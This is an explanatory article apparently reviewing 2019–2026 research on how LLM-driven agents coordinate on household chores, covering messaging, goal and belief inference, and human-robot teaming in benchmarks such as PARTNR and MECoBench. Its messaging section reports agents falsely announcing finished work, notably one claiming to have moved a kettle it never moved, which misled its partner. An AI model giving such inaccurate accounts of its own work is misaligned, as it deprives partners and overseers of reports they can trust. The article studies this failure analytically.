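PARTNR's agents can't normally talk. In May 2026, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür reported testing two versions of a message channel between the robot and the human figure. In one, an agent that sends a message gives up its action for that turn, as in C-WAH. In the other, the planner writes a message and chooses an action in the same reply, so the agent can still act that turn. For each version, they used one prompt to tell the agents to write only when necessary and another to encourage them to write more.

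With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, controlling both agents, the results were:

| Messages | Success rate | Percent complete | Identical simultaneous actions | Messages per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 76% | 94% | 0 |
| Costed | 53% | 72% | 1.5% | 3.8 |
| Costed, encouraged | 47% | 62% | 0% | 4.2 |
| Free | 41% | 52% | 22% | 13.4 |
| Free, encouraged | 39% | 41% | 1.4% | 19.2 |

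The agents almost stopped choosing the same action at the same time, yet they completed fewer tasks. The same thing happened with the other two models. When the agents could send messages at a cost, success fell by 37 percentage points with Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 5 with Mistral Large.

The fall in clashes from 94 to 1.5 percent probably saved less work than its size suggests. The measure covers only the moments when both planners choose an action at once, and counts how often they pick the same action on the same target. These moments can be rare in PARTNR because the agents' timing is staggered. That would explain how silent pairs could clash at 94 percent of them and still finish 71 percent of the tasks. When writing a message takes a turn, part of the drop may be automatic, because an agent that is writing can't duplicate its partner's action. But clashes also fell a lot when messages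 didn't take a turn, so the messages did help the agents split up the work.

Costed messages lowered percent complete by only 4 points, much less than they lowered success. The two averages imply that talking pairs met about 40 percent of their sub-goals on average in failed attempts, compared with 17 percent for silent pairs. Many talking pairs therefore seem to have done a fair part of the task before stopping or going wrong. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür found a matching pattern in the logs, where one agent would announce that a stage was complete, the other would confirm it, and both would stop with work left to do. Silent pairs on the same tasks carried on and finished.

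Messages did much more harm when they were free and encouraged. The same calculation gives about 3 percent for the failed attempts of pairs in this condition, so they achieved almost nothing when they failed.

### Did talking give them the same picture of the house?

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür wanted to know whether messages bring the agents' knowledge of the house closer together. They compare two overlaps:

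observation overlap = things both agents have seen / things at least one has seen

belief overlap = things both have seen or heard about / things at least one has seen or heard about

The gap is belief overlap minus observation overlap. It is zero for silent pairs and should be positive if messages give the agents more knowledge in common.

Suppose the robot has seen the truck, the ball and the first cup, and the human figure has seen both cups. Both have seen one of the four objects, so the observation overlap is 1/4. The robot then tells the human about the truck and the ball. The human now knows about all four objects and the robot still knows about three, so the belief overlap is 3/4 and the gap is +0.50.

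If the robot instead mentions a basket and a tray that neither agent has seen, the method adds both to the human's list. The agents still share only the first cup, now out of six things, so the belief overlap is 1/6, or 0.17, and the gap is −0.08.

The second case was closer to what happened. The gap was −0.15 with costed messages and −0.05 with free ones. Across the conditions, 60 to 69 percent of mentions were of things neither agent had seen. With costed messages, 337 of 511 mentions were of this kind, and only 59 were of things the sender had seen and the receiver hadn't. When Dongre and Hakkani-Tür left out the things neither agent had seen, the gap rose to +0.19 with costed messages and +0.06 with free ones. They conclude that accurate messages did align the agents' knowledge, but that references to unseen things cancelled the benefit.

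The finding that most mentions were of unseen things is stronger than the negative gap. The method adds an unseen basket to the receiver's list but not to the sender's, even though the sender mentioned it. If the basket went on both lists, the two agents in the example would share three things out of six, and the gap would be +0.25. That would not be a loss of agreement, but agreeing about a basket that may not exist would not help the agents do the chores.

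Some mentions of objects that neither agent has seen are sensible, such as "Look for the lamp" when the instruction mentions a lamp that nobody has found yet. The share of mentions that were mistakes must therefore be lower than 60 to 69 percent, though the study doesn't report how much lower. But the main count includes only objects that a message refers to by their simulator names, such as `toy_food_1`. In a check of 60 messages, a language model that also recognised ordinary descriptions found 206 mentions instead of 63, and in 82 percent of them neither agent had seen the object.

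Pairs that could talk also had less overlap in what they saw. Silent pairs ended with an observation overlap of 0.92, meaning both agents had seen nearly everything that either had seen. With costed messages, the overlap was 0.67. Some of that difference may be a good sign, since partners who divide up the rooms don't need to look in the same cupboards. But the messages didn't make up for what each agent had missed. Even excluding unseen things, belief overlap was only about 0.86, below the overlap that silent pairs reached by walking around.

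Another measure tests whether agents choose to mention what their partner doesn't know. It takes the share of mentioned things that the sender had seen but the receiver hadn't, and subtracts the same share calculated over everything the sender had seen. An agent that mentioned things it had seen at random would score about zero. The agents scored −0.085 with costed messages and −0.232 with free ones. Mentioning things neither agent had seen also lowers the score, so a negative score doesn't prove that agents avoided sharing news. The drop between the two versions is more informative. Once messages were free, agents kept sending nearly identical status updates, which told their partner nothing new.

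### One job saved and one ruined

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür describe a task that two agents failed in silence but completed when they could send messages, which carried a penalty. The instruction was to put a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then move both to the kitchen shelves. Without messages, the agents met only a third of the sub-goals. With messages, the robot proposed putting the pineapple on the kitchen counter first and asked the human figure to wait for its report before moving anything to the shelves. The human figure agreed. The robot then reported that the pineapple was in place and gave the exact command for putting the toy food beside it, and the pair completed every sub-goal. The method still classed two of the four things named in that last message as unseen by either agent, which is another reason not to treat every such mention as an error.

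Free-form messages caused a pair to fail a different task, which was to bring an electric kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway, one after another, and then put all three on a chair in the dining room. At the first step, the robot announced that it had moved the kettle. It hadn't, and the human figure reported at the same time that it couldn't find one. One step later, the human accepted the robot's claim, while the robot now wrote that it didn't know where the kettle was. The human insisted that this part was finished. They couldn't find the lamp and agreed to skip it, then did the same with the backpack. In the end, the human announced that it was putting the kettle on a chair, though it had no kettle. The pair met none of the sub-goals, while a silent pair had met 83 percent.

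Both agents had correct information at some point. The robot's second message was true and would have corrected the plan, but by then the human figure trusted the earlier message more. Zhang and colleagues had observed that CoELA agents rarely argued and readily accepted each other's plans. They considered this good for cooperation and warned only that a malicious partner could exploit it. In the kettle episode, a partner caused harm simply by being mistaken.

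### How reliable are the PARTNR figures?

The direction of the result is fairly convincing, because success fell with all three models and every version of the messages. The exact numbers are less reliable. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür began with 100 tasks and dropped 20 because at least one talking condition never ended properly. That should leave 80, though the text gives the number as 100 in one place. But the success rate of 0.706 for silent pairs can't come from 80 attempts, since 56 successes would give 0.700 and 57 would give 0.713. All five success rates fit 51 attempts, with 36 successes for silent pairs and 27 with costed messages. If 51 is right, the difference in the main comparison is nine tasks.

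Dropping the 20 tasks may also have made the talking pairs' results look better than they were, if the attempts that never ended did so because the agents got stuck.

All three models are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models may be less likely to write about objects nobody has seen or confirm work nobody has done, so the study is better evidence of how messages can go wrong than of how often they do now.

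### When silence is worse

Liu and colleagues, using newer models on MECoBench, found the opposite. In their standard arrangement, every agent can send one message to the others before each action, at no cost in actions. They ran pairs with and without these messages, both where the agents could go anywhere and where each had to stay in its own zone and pass objects across:

| Model | Free movement, with messages | Free movement, silent | Separate zones, with messages | Separate zones, silent |
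|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 83% | 72% | 82% | 18% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94% | 86% | 61% | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 80% | 58% | 36% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46% | 27% | 7% | 4% |

Success rates were lower without messages in every comparison. The three better models lost between 7 and 22 percentage points when the agents could move freely, and between 29 and 65 when the agents had to hand things over.

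A direct handover is hard to arrange without messages, because the agents have to meet, and one has to offer the object while the other chooses to receive it. An agent holding a plate at one door can't know that its partner is waiting at another. When messages were removed, the share of failed handovers rose from 32 to 49 percent with Gemma4-31B and from 40 to 90 percent with Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3-VL-8B never attempted one.

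Results from other kinds of task fit this pattern. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), removing messages hurt coordination more than removing the agents' notes or their reasoning, for both models tested. Messages were particularly important when teammates had to act in the same step or soon after one another. Silent agents also face a simple limit, which *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies to pairs working in Minecraft. If two equally likely jobs look the same to an agent but call for different actions, and only its partner can tell them apart, the agent will choose correctly at most half the time.

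In tasks where agents could move freely, a talking pair didn't always do better than a lone agent. A lone Gemma4-31B agent succeeded in 83 percent of these tasks, a silent pair in 72 percent and a talking pair in 83 percent, so talking only made up for the drop caused by adding a second agent. With Qwen3-VL-32B, a talking pair did better than a lone agent, while a silent pair did not.

Liu and colleagues write that messages matter more as teams grow. This was true of Qwen3-VL-32B, whose silent teams fell to 47 percent with four agents, while teams that could exchange messages reached 84 percent. But with the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, messages added 19 points for pairs and only 15 for teams of four.

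Longer conversations didn't help much. In one variant, the agents took turns speaking and could keep going until they agreed on what to do. When Gemma4-31B could move freely, it used 27 percent more text per step this way, and its success rate was 80 percent instead of 83. Its success rate was slightly higher, at 86 percent, when one agent collected reports and told the other what to do.

### Which messages went with success?

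Liu and colleagues also sorted the messages by keywords and compared attempts that contained each kind with attempts that didn't. The table shows the difference in success rate, in percentage points:

| Kind of message | Example | Free movement | Separate zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete request | Grab the second apple from the kitchen | +12.2 | +13.1 |
| Own plan | I'll get the puddings, then check the fridge | +4.6 | +16.9 |
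| Own location | I'm in the bathroom, heading for the kitchen | +9.1 | +7.6 |
| Object found | The cupcake is on the desk | +5.0 | −6.7 |
| Broad assignment | I'll handle the kitchen and the bathroom | +1.9 | −11.5 |
| Correction | I picked up the wrong glass | −6.7 | −11.3 |
| Question | Do you have the cupcake? | −10.1 | −15.5 |

Concrete requests were associated with success in both kinds of task, but vague assignments were not. This makes sense, because the partner can act on "grab the second apple" immediately, but after hearing "handling the kitchen" it still has to work out what is left for it to do.

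These are correlations, however, and they combine all the models. A strong model may both write clearer requests and do the chores better, without the requests causing the success. Attempts in which agents asked questions involved more objects, and the agents reported being stuck roughly twice as often, so they probably asked questions because they were having trouble.

Corrections are the clearest case, because Liu and colleagues partly adjusted for the difficulty. Agents mostly correct themselves or each other after picking up the wrong object. Among free-movement attempts with at least one such mistake, those with a correction succeeded 5.1 points less often, but they also contained more mistakes. Among attempts with similar numbers of mistakes, those with corrections succeeded 2.4 points more often. A similar adjustment might change some of the other rows.

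The number of messages is an even poorer guide to success. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested teams in *AgentWorld*, a role-playing game where agents can coordinate only by chat. Teams using Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 26.6 messages on average and succeeded in 45 percent of tasks, while teams using DeepSeek R1-70B sent 7.5 and succeeded in 20 percent. In PARTNR, by contrast, the pairs that wrote the most had the lowest success rate.

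### A shared notebook instead of messages

Agents can also share information without messaging each other. In another MECoBench variant, all the agents could read and update a shared memory. Each agent recorded where it was, what it was holding and what it planned to do, and claimed the object it would fetch next so that the others could choose something else.

With the two Qwen3-VL models, shared memory worked better than messages when the agents could move freely, and it used far less text. It did worse than messages when the agents had to pass objects between zones. An entry recording that an agent has claimed the wine is enough to stop its partner from going after the same bottle, and it stays useful for many turns. Meeting at a door requires knowing what the partner is about to do, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this may still need explicit messages.

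### Why do the studies disagree?

The explanation that researchers have tested most directly is that messages use up turns, but this doesn't account for the losses in PARTNR. When messages no longer used turns, the success rate fell further. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of lost turns, because the change also altered the format of the planner's replies and led to three or four times as many messages. Still, when messages did use turns, agents sent fewer than four per attempt on average, which could hardly have taken enough time to make so many tasks fail. Lost turns are a better explanation for CoELA, where the score was the number of steps and every message added one.

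Liu and colleagues ran the same chores with and without separate zones and found that task structure clearly affects how much messages help. But messages also helped when the agents could move freely, as they more nearly can in PARTNR, so structure alone can't explain why messages did harm in PARTNR.

An obvious possible explanation is that the models in MECoBench are one to two years newer. Nobody has yet reported repeating Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's experiment with current models, so this is untested. Greater general ability can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that fails most MECoBench tasks, still did better with messages than without.

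Whether talking helps could depend a lot on whether the agents know where things are. MECoBench usually gives agents a list of possible locations, so they can write about real objects from the start. The agents in PARTNR had to find the objects first, and until then they could easily write about things neither of them had seen. Liu and colleagues removed the list in some runs and the messages in others, but they never removed both together, which they would need to do to test whether talking still helps when the agents have to search.

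The progress report in MECoBench's prompts may be just as important. An agent that hears "the kettle is in the entryway" can check the claim against the report. PARTNR's agents had only their own records and each other's messages, and false reports of finished work were among their main failures. MECoBench's agents rarely announced that a task was complete when it wasn't. Neither study varied the progress report, so its effect is a guess, but adding it to PARTNR or removing it from MECoBench would be an easy test. A robot in a real home would have no simulator to supply the report and would have to check the rooms itself.

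## Do the agents understand what their partner is doing?

An agent that gets no messages, or can't trust the ones it gets, has to work out what its partner is doing by watching. This takes several abilities. If a robot watches a human figure take two plates from a cupboard, it might:

- see the action (the human is holding two plates)
- infer the goal (the human is setting the table for two)
- infer a limit (the human keeps failing to reach the glasses on the top shelf)
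- predict the next action (the human will carry the plates to the table)

An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it can know that the table has to be set without knowing whether its partner will fetch forks or glasses next. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what others know, believe and want. Researchers disagree about to what extent language models have it.

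### Inferring the goal

*Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2020) is an early test of goal inference in VirtualHome. A helper watches another agent do a chore once. Both agents then start in a different apartment, where the helper has to help with the same chore without being told the goal.

A goal has two to eight conditions, such as two plates and one wineglass on the dinner table. The conditions come from 30 types and cover five activities, including washing dishes and putting away groceries. The test goals are combinations that don't appear in the 1,011 training tasks, so the helper can't just recall a goal it has seen before.

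The helper uses a neural network trained to infer the goal. The network takes in the state of the visible objects at each step of the demonstration, and at the end it estimates how many times each of the 30 conditions appears in the goal. Precision is the share of predicted conditions that belong to the goal, and recall is the share of the goal's conditions that the network predicts.

| What the network received | Precision | Recall |
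|---|---|---|
| The whole demonstration | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Only the last observation | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| The main agent's actions | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The whole demonstration, with two activities mixed | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Guessing at random would score below 0.1. The almost perfect result with actions suggests that the goal was easy to infer from an exact record of what the main agent did. It helps that the main agent is a program that works only towards its goal. A person might stop to water a plant while setting the table, which would make their goal harder to infer.

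The best helpers chose their actions with a search-based planner. Puig and colleagues measured the benefit as

speed-up = steps taken alone / steps taken together − 1

so a chore that takes 100 steps alone and 80 with help has a speed-up of 0.25. On the tasks that mixed two activities, the best helper produced an average speed-up of 0.21, but the success rate fell from 95 percent without a helper to 89 percent with one. A helper that has the goal partly wrong can save time on some tasks and ruin others.

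The same planner did more harm than good when given a random goal. The two agents kept undoing each other's work, with conflicts in 40 percent of attempts. A helper that acted at random did no significant harm, and sometimes helped by opening a cupboard and letting the main agent see inside. Among helpers without full knowledge of the house, the best was one that knew the true goal and planned around what the main agent was going to do. So predicting a partner's actions can help when the prediction is good.

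*Watch-And-Help* separates watching from helping, but a home robot would usually have to do both at once. *NOPA* (2023) introduced an online version of the test, in which the helper infers the goal while the main agent is working. The helper may pursue the wrong goal if it acts on a guess too early, but waiting too long leaves it little to do.

One way to handle this is to keep several possible goals in mind and update their probabilities with Bayes' rule:

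P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose the helper initially considers a table for one and a table for two equally likely. The main agent takes a second plate 90 percent of the time when setting the table for two, and 10 percent of the time when setting it for one. If the main agent takes a second plate, the helper's estimated probability of a table for two rises from 50 to 90 percent. Until then, the helper can fetch a fork, which is useful either way.

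*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to make this kind of estimate in one pass by rewarding them for proposing goals that would make the observed actions likely. On the online household test, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made the main agent 2.3 percent faster before this training and 19.1 percent faster after it. A variant trained to give only its single best guess made the agent 10.3 percent faster. Without special training, Gemini-3-Flash made it 17.7 percent faster and GPT-5.2 made it 9.4 percent faster.

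The large models ran without extended reasoning because the helper had to respond quickly, so these figures may understate what the models can infer. In a simpler grid world, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash changed their guesses so often that the helper kept turning around and never picked anything up.

### Noticing what a partner can't do

Du, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation*, built a test called CHAIC, in which the helper has to infer both the partner's goal and its physical limits. The test runs in ThreeDWorld and has four partners with limits:

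- a child, 1.2 metres tall, who can reach up to 1.5 metres
- a wheelchair user, who can reach between 0.25 and 1.5 metres and can't get past obstacles such as a couch
- a person walking a bicycle, who moves slowly and is with a child who may run away
- a frail person with a sixth of normal strength

A partner that attempts something beyond its limits can still succeed, with probability

exp(−δ/α) / β

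where δ is how far the action exceeds the limit, and α and β are constants. With invented constants of α = 0.5 metres and β = 2, the child would succeed in taking a vase from a 2-metre shelf about 18 percent of the time. A helper that watches the child may therefore see several failed attempts, and these are its main clue.

The helper sees only through its own camera. One version combined GPT-4 with a video model trained to recognise the partner's actions and whether they failed. The score is the share of the wanted objects that the pair delivers before time runs out:

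| Task | Partner | No helper | Random helper | GPT-4 helper | Fully informed helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | No limits | 53% | 52% | 65% | 77% |
| Objects on the floor | Wheelchair user | 51% | 50% | 70% | 82% |
| Obstacles between rooms | Wheelchair user | 7% | 21% | 42% | 60% |
| Objects high up | Child | 30% | 27% | 38% | 49% |
| Containers high up | Child | 37% | 36% | 49% | 69% |
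| High destination | Child | 28% | 33% | 36% | 61% |
| Shopping | Person with bicycle | 37% | 39% | 58% | 61% |
| Moving house | Frail person | 17% | 48% | 69% | 76% |

The GPT-4 helper improved the result in every task, but it often failed to infer what its partner wanted. In the indoor tasks, only 25 to 47 percent of the objects it delivered were wanted, compared with 82 to 91 percent for the fully informed helper. When the partner had no limits, the figure was 25 percent, about the same as the random helper's 24 percent. The moving task requires little inference because all the furniture has to go onto the truck, and even a random helper nearly triples the score.

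In the task with obstacles, which is the most revealing, a sensible helper would first clear the way so that the wheelchair user could move between rooms. The helpers using GPT-4 and GPT-4o often left the obstacles in place and carried objects by themselves. This still raised the score considerably, so a better score doesn't show that a helper has understood its partner's limits. CHAIC has no separate measure of whether the helper noticed those limits.

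Poor vision explains part of the trouble. The video model was 86 percent accurate on its validation clips, but during the tasks the helper was often too far away or had its view blocked. *Smart Help* (2024) makes this easier by giving the helper a symbolic description of the scene, from which it has to infer the partner's goal and capabilities. All the CHAIC results come from mid-2024 models, so they are now more useful for showing how such tests work than for judging current models.

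### Seeing, sharing and predicting

In PARTNR, both agents know the instruction, so neither has to infer the goal. This makes it easier to study the difference between seeing what a partner is doing and predicting what it will do next. In October 2026, Szlatincsán and colleagues reported testing this with four planners on the 1,000 validation tasks. Each agent started with only its own view of the house, and the researchers switched three aids on and off:

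- **Partner's state:** While the agents are in the same room, each planner reads a short description of what the other is visibly doing, such as picking up an apple. It also learns what the partner can see at that moment.
- **Shared locations:** When the agents are in the same room, the software combines their records of the objects. The merged record doesn't show which agent supplied an entry.
- **Prediction:** The planner has to name its partner's next action before choosing its own.

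There are eight combinations of these aids, which makes 32 runs for the four planners. The table shows extraneous effort, followed by simulation steps, for the runs without prediction:

| Planner | Neither aid | Partner's state | Shared locations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62%, 4,214 | 59%, 4,022 | 70%, 4,914 | 59%, 3,781 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39%, 3,056 | 37%, 3,425 | 43%, 3,041 | 37%, 3,095 |
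| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 44%, 4,118 | 33%, 3,193 | 38%, 3,081 | 33%, 2,911 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38%, 3,857 | 28%, 3,112 | 35%, 2,951 | 28%, 2,794 |

Seeing the partner's state reduced extraneous effort for every planner. A robot that sees the human pick up a plate can avoid going after the same one. Sharing locations cut Gemini's time by 25 percent and DeepSeek's by 23 percent, mostly by avoiding repeated searches.

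Szlatincsán and colleagues conclude that seeing the partner's state mainly improves work quality and that sharing locations mainly improves speed. But seeing the partner's state also cut Gemini's time by 22 percent and DeepSeek's by 19 percent. For the three stronger planners, no combination of the two aids changed the success rate by more than 1.5 percentage points.

Shared locations without the partner's state hurt the weakest planner, Llama 3.1 8B, which took 17 percent longer and whose success rate fell from 61 to 54 percent. The researchers attribute this to new objects appearing in its world graph with no sign of who was using them. For example, a cup that the human has just found and is about to wash looks like one that still needs to be dealt with. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, but the explanation is consistent with the finding that adding the partner's state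 removed the harm.

### Why did predicting the partner make things worse?

Being told to predict the partner's next action lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons. Each cell shows the rate without prediction and then with it:

| Planner | Neither aid | Partner's state | Shared locations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9 → 55.0% | 58.8 → 56.6% | 54.3 → 56.2% | 62.3 → 57.2% |
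| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0 → 72.9% | 76.2 → 72.5% | 76.9 → 72.1% | 77.5 → 72.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 80.4 → 76.0% | 81.2 → 79.1% | 79.9 → 75.8% | 81.1 → 78.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.3 → 75.2% | 83.6 → 78.4% | 82.2 → 75.6% | 82.4 → 80.0% |

The likely cause is that agents acted on wrong predictions. A planner that wrongly expects its partner to handle a sub-task may leave it undone, as with the ball under the chair in the toys-and-cups job. Extraneous effort fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons, which suggests the agents were leaving more work to each other rather than getting in each other's way more often.

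DeepSeek's results also support this explanation. As the other aids raised its robot's prediction accuracy from 28 to 49 percent, the drop in success shrank from 7.1 to 2.4 points. But the Llama planners don't show this pattern.

The instruction to predict also made the prompt longer and added a description of the partner's actions, and either change could be a cause. Replies were limited to 250 tokens, the word fragments that language models write in, so reasoning about the partner may have left less room for reasoning about the agent's own next move. To separate these effects, researchers could have the planner write equally long notes about something other than the partner.

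Szlatincsán and colleagues ran each setting only once. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error of a single success rate is 1.2 to 1.6 points, so the smallest drop, 2.1 points, could easily be chance. The consistency of the drops is better evidence. If prediction made no difference and the 16 comparisons were independent, a result this lopsided would occur about one time in 1,900. The comparisons reuse the same planners and tasks, so they aren't fully independent, but chance still seems an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern.

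### How accurate were the predictions?

The answer depends on what counts as a correct prediction, because the partner is usually in the middle of an action when the planner makes one. Suppose a human partner is walking to a table with a cup and will then put it down. Under lenient scoring, the planner can predict either the current or the next action, so "walk to the table" and "put the cup on the table" are both correct. Under strict scoring, only "put the cup on the table" is correct.

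The best planner under lenient scoring, Llama 3.1 70B with both aids, named the right type of action about 56 percent of the time, while the best strict result was about 35 percent. Seeing the partner's state raised this planner's lenient score by about 14 points but its strict score by only about 7, so roughly half of the apparent gain came from recognising what the partner was already doing.

A useful prediction must also include the objects and places involved, because a robot that knows only that its partner will pick something up can't tell which object to leave alone. With both aids, Llama 3.1 70B's robot got the type of action right in 55.5 percent of cases under lenient scoring. It also got the objects and places right in 61.4 percent of those cases, so the whole prediction was correct in 34 percent of all cases (0.555 × 0.614).

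Missing information explains some of the errors. Once the partner has finished, the only correct prediction is that the partner is done, but a robot in another room could not see this. In the runs with neither of the other aids, DeepSeek's robot made 39 percent of its predictions after the human had finished.

Even with complete knowledge of the house, the two Llama planners wrongly predicted the type of action their partner would take next more than half the time. Asking for predictions lowered success in all four of these comparisons too, though by only 1.6 and 0.6 points for Llama 3.1 70B. With complete knowledge, 86 to 94 percent of the extraneous effort remained, so most of it must have come from poor coordination rather than from not knowing where things were.

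### The robot does more, but the human finishes last

The robot completed between 52 and 61 percent of the sub-tasks in each of the 32 runs. Yet in 25 of them, including every run without prediction, the simulated human made a larger share of its planner calls after its partner had finished than the robot did. With Gemini and no aids, for example, 36 percent of the human's calls came after the robot was done, compared with 27 percent of the robot's calls after the human was done.

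One likely reason is that the steps only the human can do tend to come late in a task. The robot can carry a cup to the sink and be finished, while the human still has to wash it. The prompts also describe the human as giving the task and the robot as receiving it, which may affect how each agent behaves.

Searching also seems to matter. When the agents had complete knowledge of the house, the gap between the two halved for Llama 3.1 70B and reversed for Llama 3.1 8B. The combination of seeing the partner's state and sharing locations narrowed the gap for all four planners, mainly by reducing the time the human spent working alone.

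This measure counts planning rather than useful work, so the human figure also appears to finish last if it ends with a pointless search. Even so, the result is a reason for caution in judging how much a robot helps by its share of sub-tasks, because a robot can do 55 percent of them and still leave its partner to do the rest alone.

### Is this theory of mind?

A sceptic could argue that these agents coordinate by reacting to what they can see, without any real model of their partner. Seeing the partner's state reduced wasted work, but telling the planners to predict the partner's next move lowered success. That instruction also raised the share of planner calls that mentioned the partner to between 55 and 100 percent, so mentioning a partner is clearly not the same as understanding it. Success at the chores doesn't prove understanding either, since DeepSeek was the best of the four planners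 at them, but its robot was the worst predictor when it had neither of the other aids.

However, the results don't show that language models lack theory of mind. Nobody asked the agents what their partner knew or believed. Predicting the next action may also be hard for anyone, because a partner that needs both a fork and a glass could sensibly fetch either first. Without people's scores on the same predictions, it's hard to say how poor 35 percent is. The planners were also far from the strongest available in late 2026.

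Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, tested beliefs more directly, with stronger models. They adapted the C-WAH tasks, gave each model a written history of what two agents had done and seen, and asked it where each agent believed the objects were. If the human moves a cup while the robot is in another room, the right answer for the robot is the cup's old location. In a separate part of the test, the model directed the rest of the job by assigning work, sending messages and exploring.

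| Model | Beliefs correct | Jobs completed | Jobs completed with correct beliefs supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49% | 12.5% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63% | 55% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% | 95% | 92.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99% | 92.5% | 97.5% |

Gemini's and GPT's scores are strong evidence that some recent models can keep track of what different agents believe, at least in tests. But a model can do the chores well without tracking beliefs nearly as well as these two. Claude identified beliefs only somewhat more accurately than Qwen3.5-27B but completed far more of the jobs. Most of Claude's errors were in cases where an agent had learned nothing new and should have kept its old belief. It was wrong in 36 percent of those cases, compared with 8 percent of cases where the agent had learned something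 new.

Giving a model correct information about its partner's beliefs also doesn't guarantee that it will use that information well. When Yin and colleagues supplied this information and asked where an agent would go to get an object, every model answered correctly at least 99 percent of the time. Yet with the same help, Qwen3.5-9B completed only one of 40 jobs. In 35 of the 40, it never assigned any work and mostly kept exploring. Qwen3.5-27B did benefit, completing 30 jobs instead of 22. The three strongest models differed by at most three jobs, too few to rank them.

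These belief questions are easier in one important way than a robot's task in PARTNR, because the model reads a complete account of what both agents did. A robot that was in the kitchen while its partner searched the bedroom has no such account. The belief overlap that Dongre and Hakkani-Tür measured doesn't show whether that robot can track its partner's beliefs, because it leaves out what each agent thinks the other knows. To find out whether the stronger models can do this, researchers would have to question them during the task, when each has only its own view.

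## What happens when the partner is a person?

An agent can learn to work almost perfectly with copies of itself and still be a poor partner for a person. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) showed this with a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it in a dish for 20 points.

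Some of the agents learned by practising with themselves, which is called self-play. Others practised with a population of artificial partners, and a third kind practised with a neural network that copied recordings of people playing together. Sixty people then each played with one kind of agent in five kitchens. The agents that had practised with the model of human play scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two.

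The agents trained without human data had learned habits that people didn't share. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, so an agent would stand waiting for a person to deliver soup from it while the person was busy filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen they usually moved as if everyone would walk round in the same direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. These habits had caused no trouble in training because their training partners had them too.

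Self-play had already produced very strong players of Go and other competitive games, where an opponent's mistake can only help. Carroll and colleagues use two small games to show how cooperation differs. In the competitive game, the agent picks the move that guarantees it 3 points, and it gets 7 if its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent picks the move that could earn both players 8 points, but they get 1 if its partner makes a mistake. An agent that expects perfect play is therefore safe against an opponent, but it can do badly when a teammate makes mistakes.

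Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of working well with an unfamiliar partner without agreeing beforehand on how to coordinate. Zero-shot coordination, a closely related term, means doing this from the first encounter with a partner the agent never trained with. A robot arriving in a new home would face this problem with everyone who lives there.

One remedy is to train agents with partners that have many different habits. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the agent trained on a deliberately varied set of conventions beat 3.25, the average score with an expert human partner, and the difference was barely significant. Even varied partners don't cover everything a person might want. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person wants to make tomato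 soup, but the agent keeps adding onions, and the mixed soups are worth nothing.

### People and robots in PARTNR

The largest household trial is part of PARTNR. Chang and colleagues recruited 129 people with no special expertise, who controlled the human figure through a web browser with a keyboard and mouse. They did the 1,000 validation tasks alone, with a second person controlling the robot, or with one of two language models controlling it. The first was Llama 3.1 70B, which worked from a prompt without fine-tuning, and the second was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers had fine-tuned on records of successful attempts.

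| Who did the work | Success rate | Simulation steps | Robot's share of sub-tasks | Extraneous effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 93% | 3,047 | – | 9% |
| Two people | 93% | 2,370 | 59% | 15% |
| Person and prompted 70B model | 91% | 4,268 | 16% | 12% |
| Person and fine-tuned 8B model | 92% | 3,443 | 26% | 13% |

Two people finished in 22 percent fewer steps than one person alone, but a person working with a robot took more steps than a person alone. According to the paper's abstract, a person with a robot took 1.5 times as many steps as two people and 1.1 times as many as one person. Those ratios match only the results for the fine-tuned model (3,443/2,370 = 1.45 and 3,443/3,047 = 1.13). With the prompted 70B model, which was not fine-tuned, a person took 1.8 times as many steps as two people and 1.4 times as many as one person alone.

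The language models got much less done with the robot than a person did. The robot did 59 percent of the sub-tasks when a person controlled it, so its body wasn't the obstacle. Unnecessary moves can't be the main reason the human-robot pairs were slower, because pairs of people made a larger share of them than either kind of human-robot pair and still finished first.

The 1,000 test tasks give a more favourable result for the small model:

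| Who did the work | Success rate | Simulation steps |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 89% | 3,938 |
| Two people | 85% | 2,668 |
| Person and prompted 70B model | 87% | 4,080 |
| Person and fine-tuned 8B model | 87% | 3,403 |

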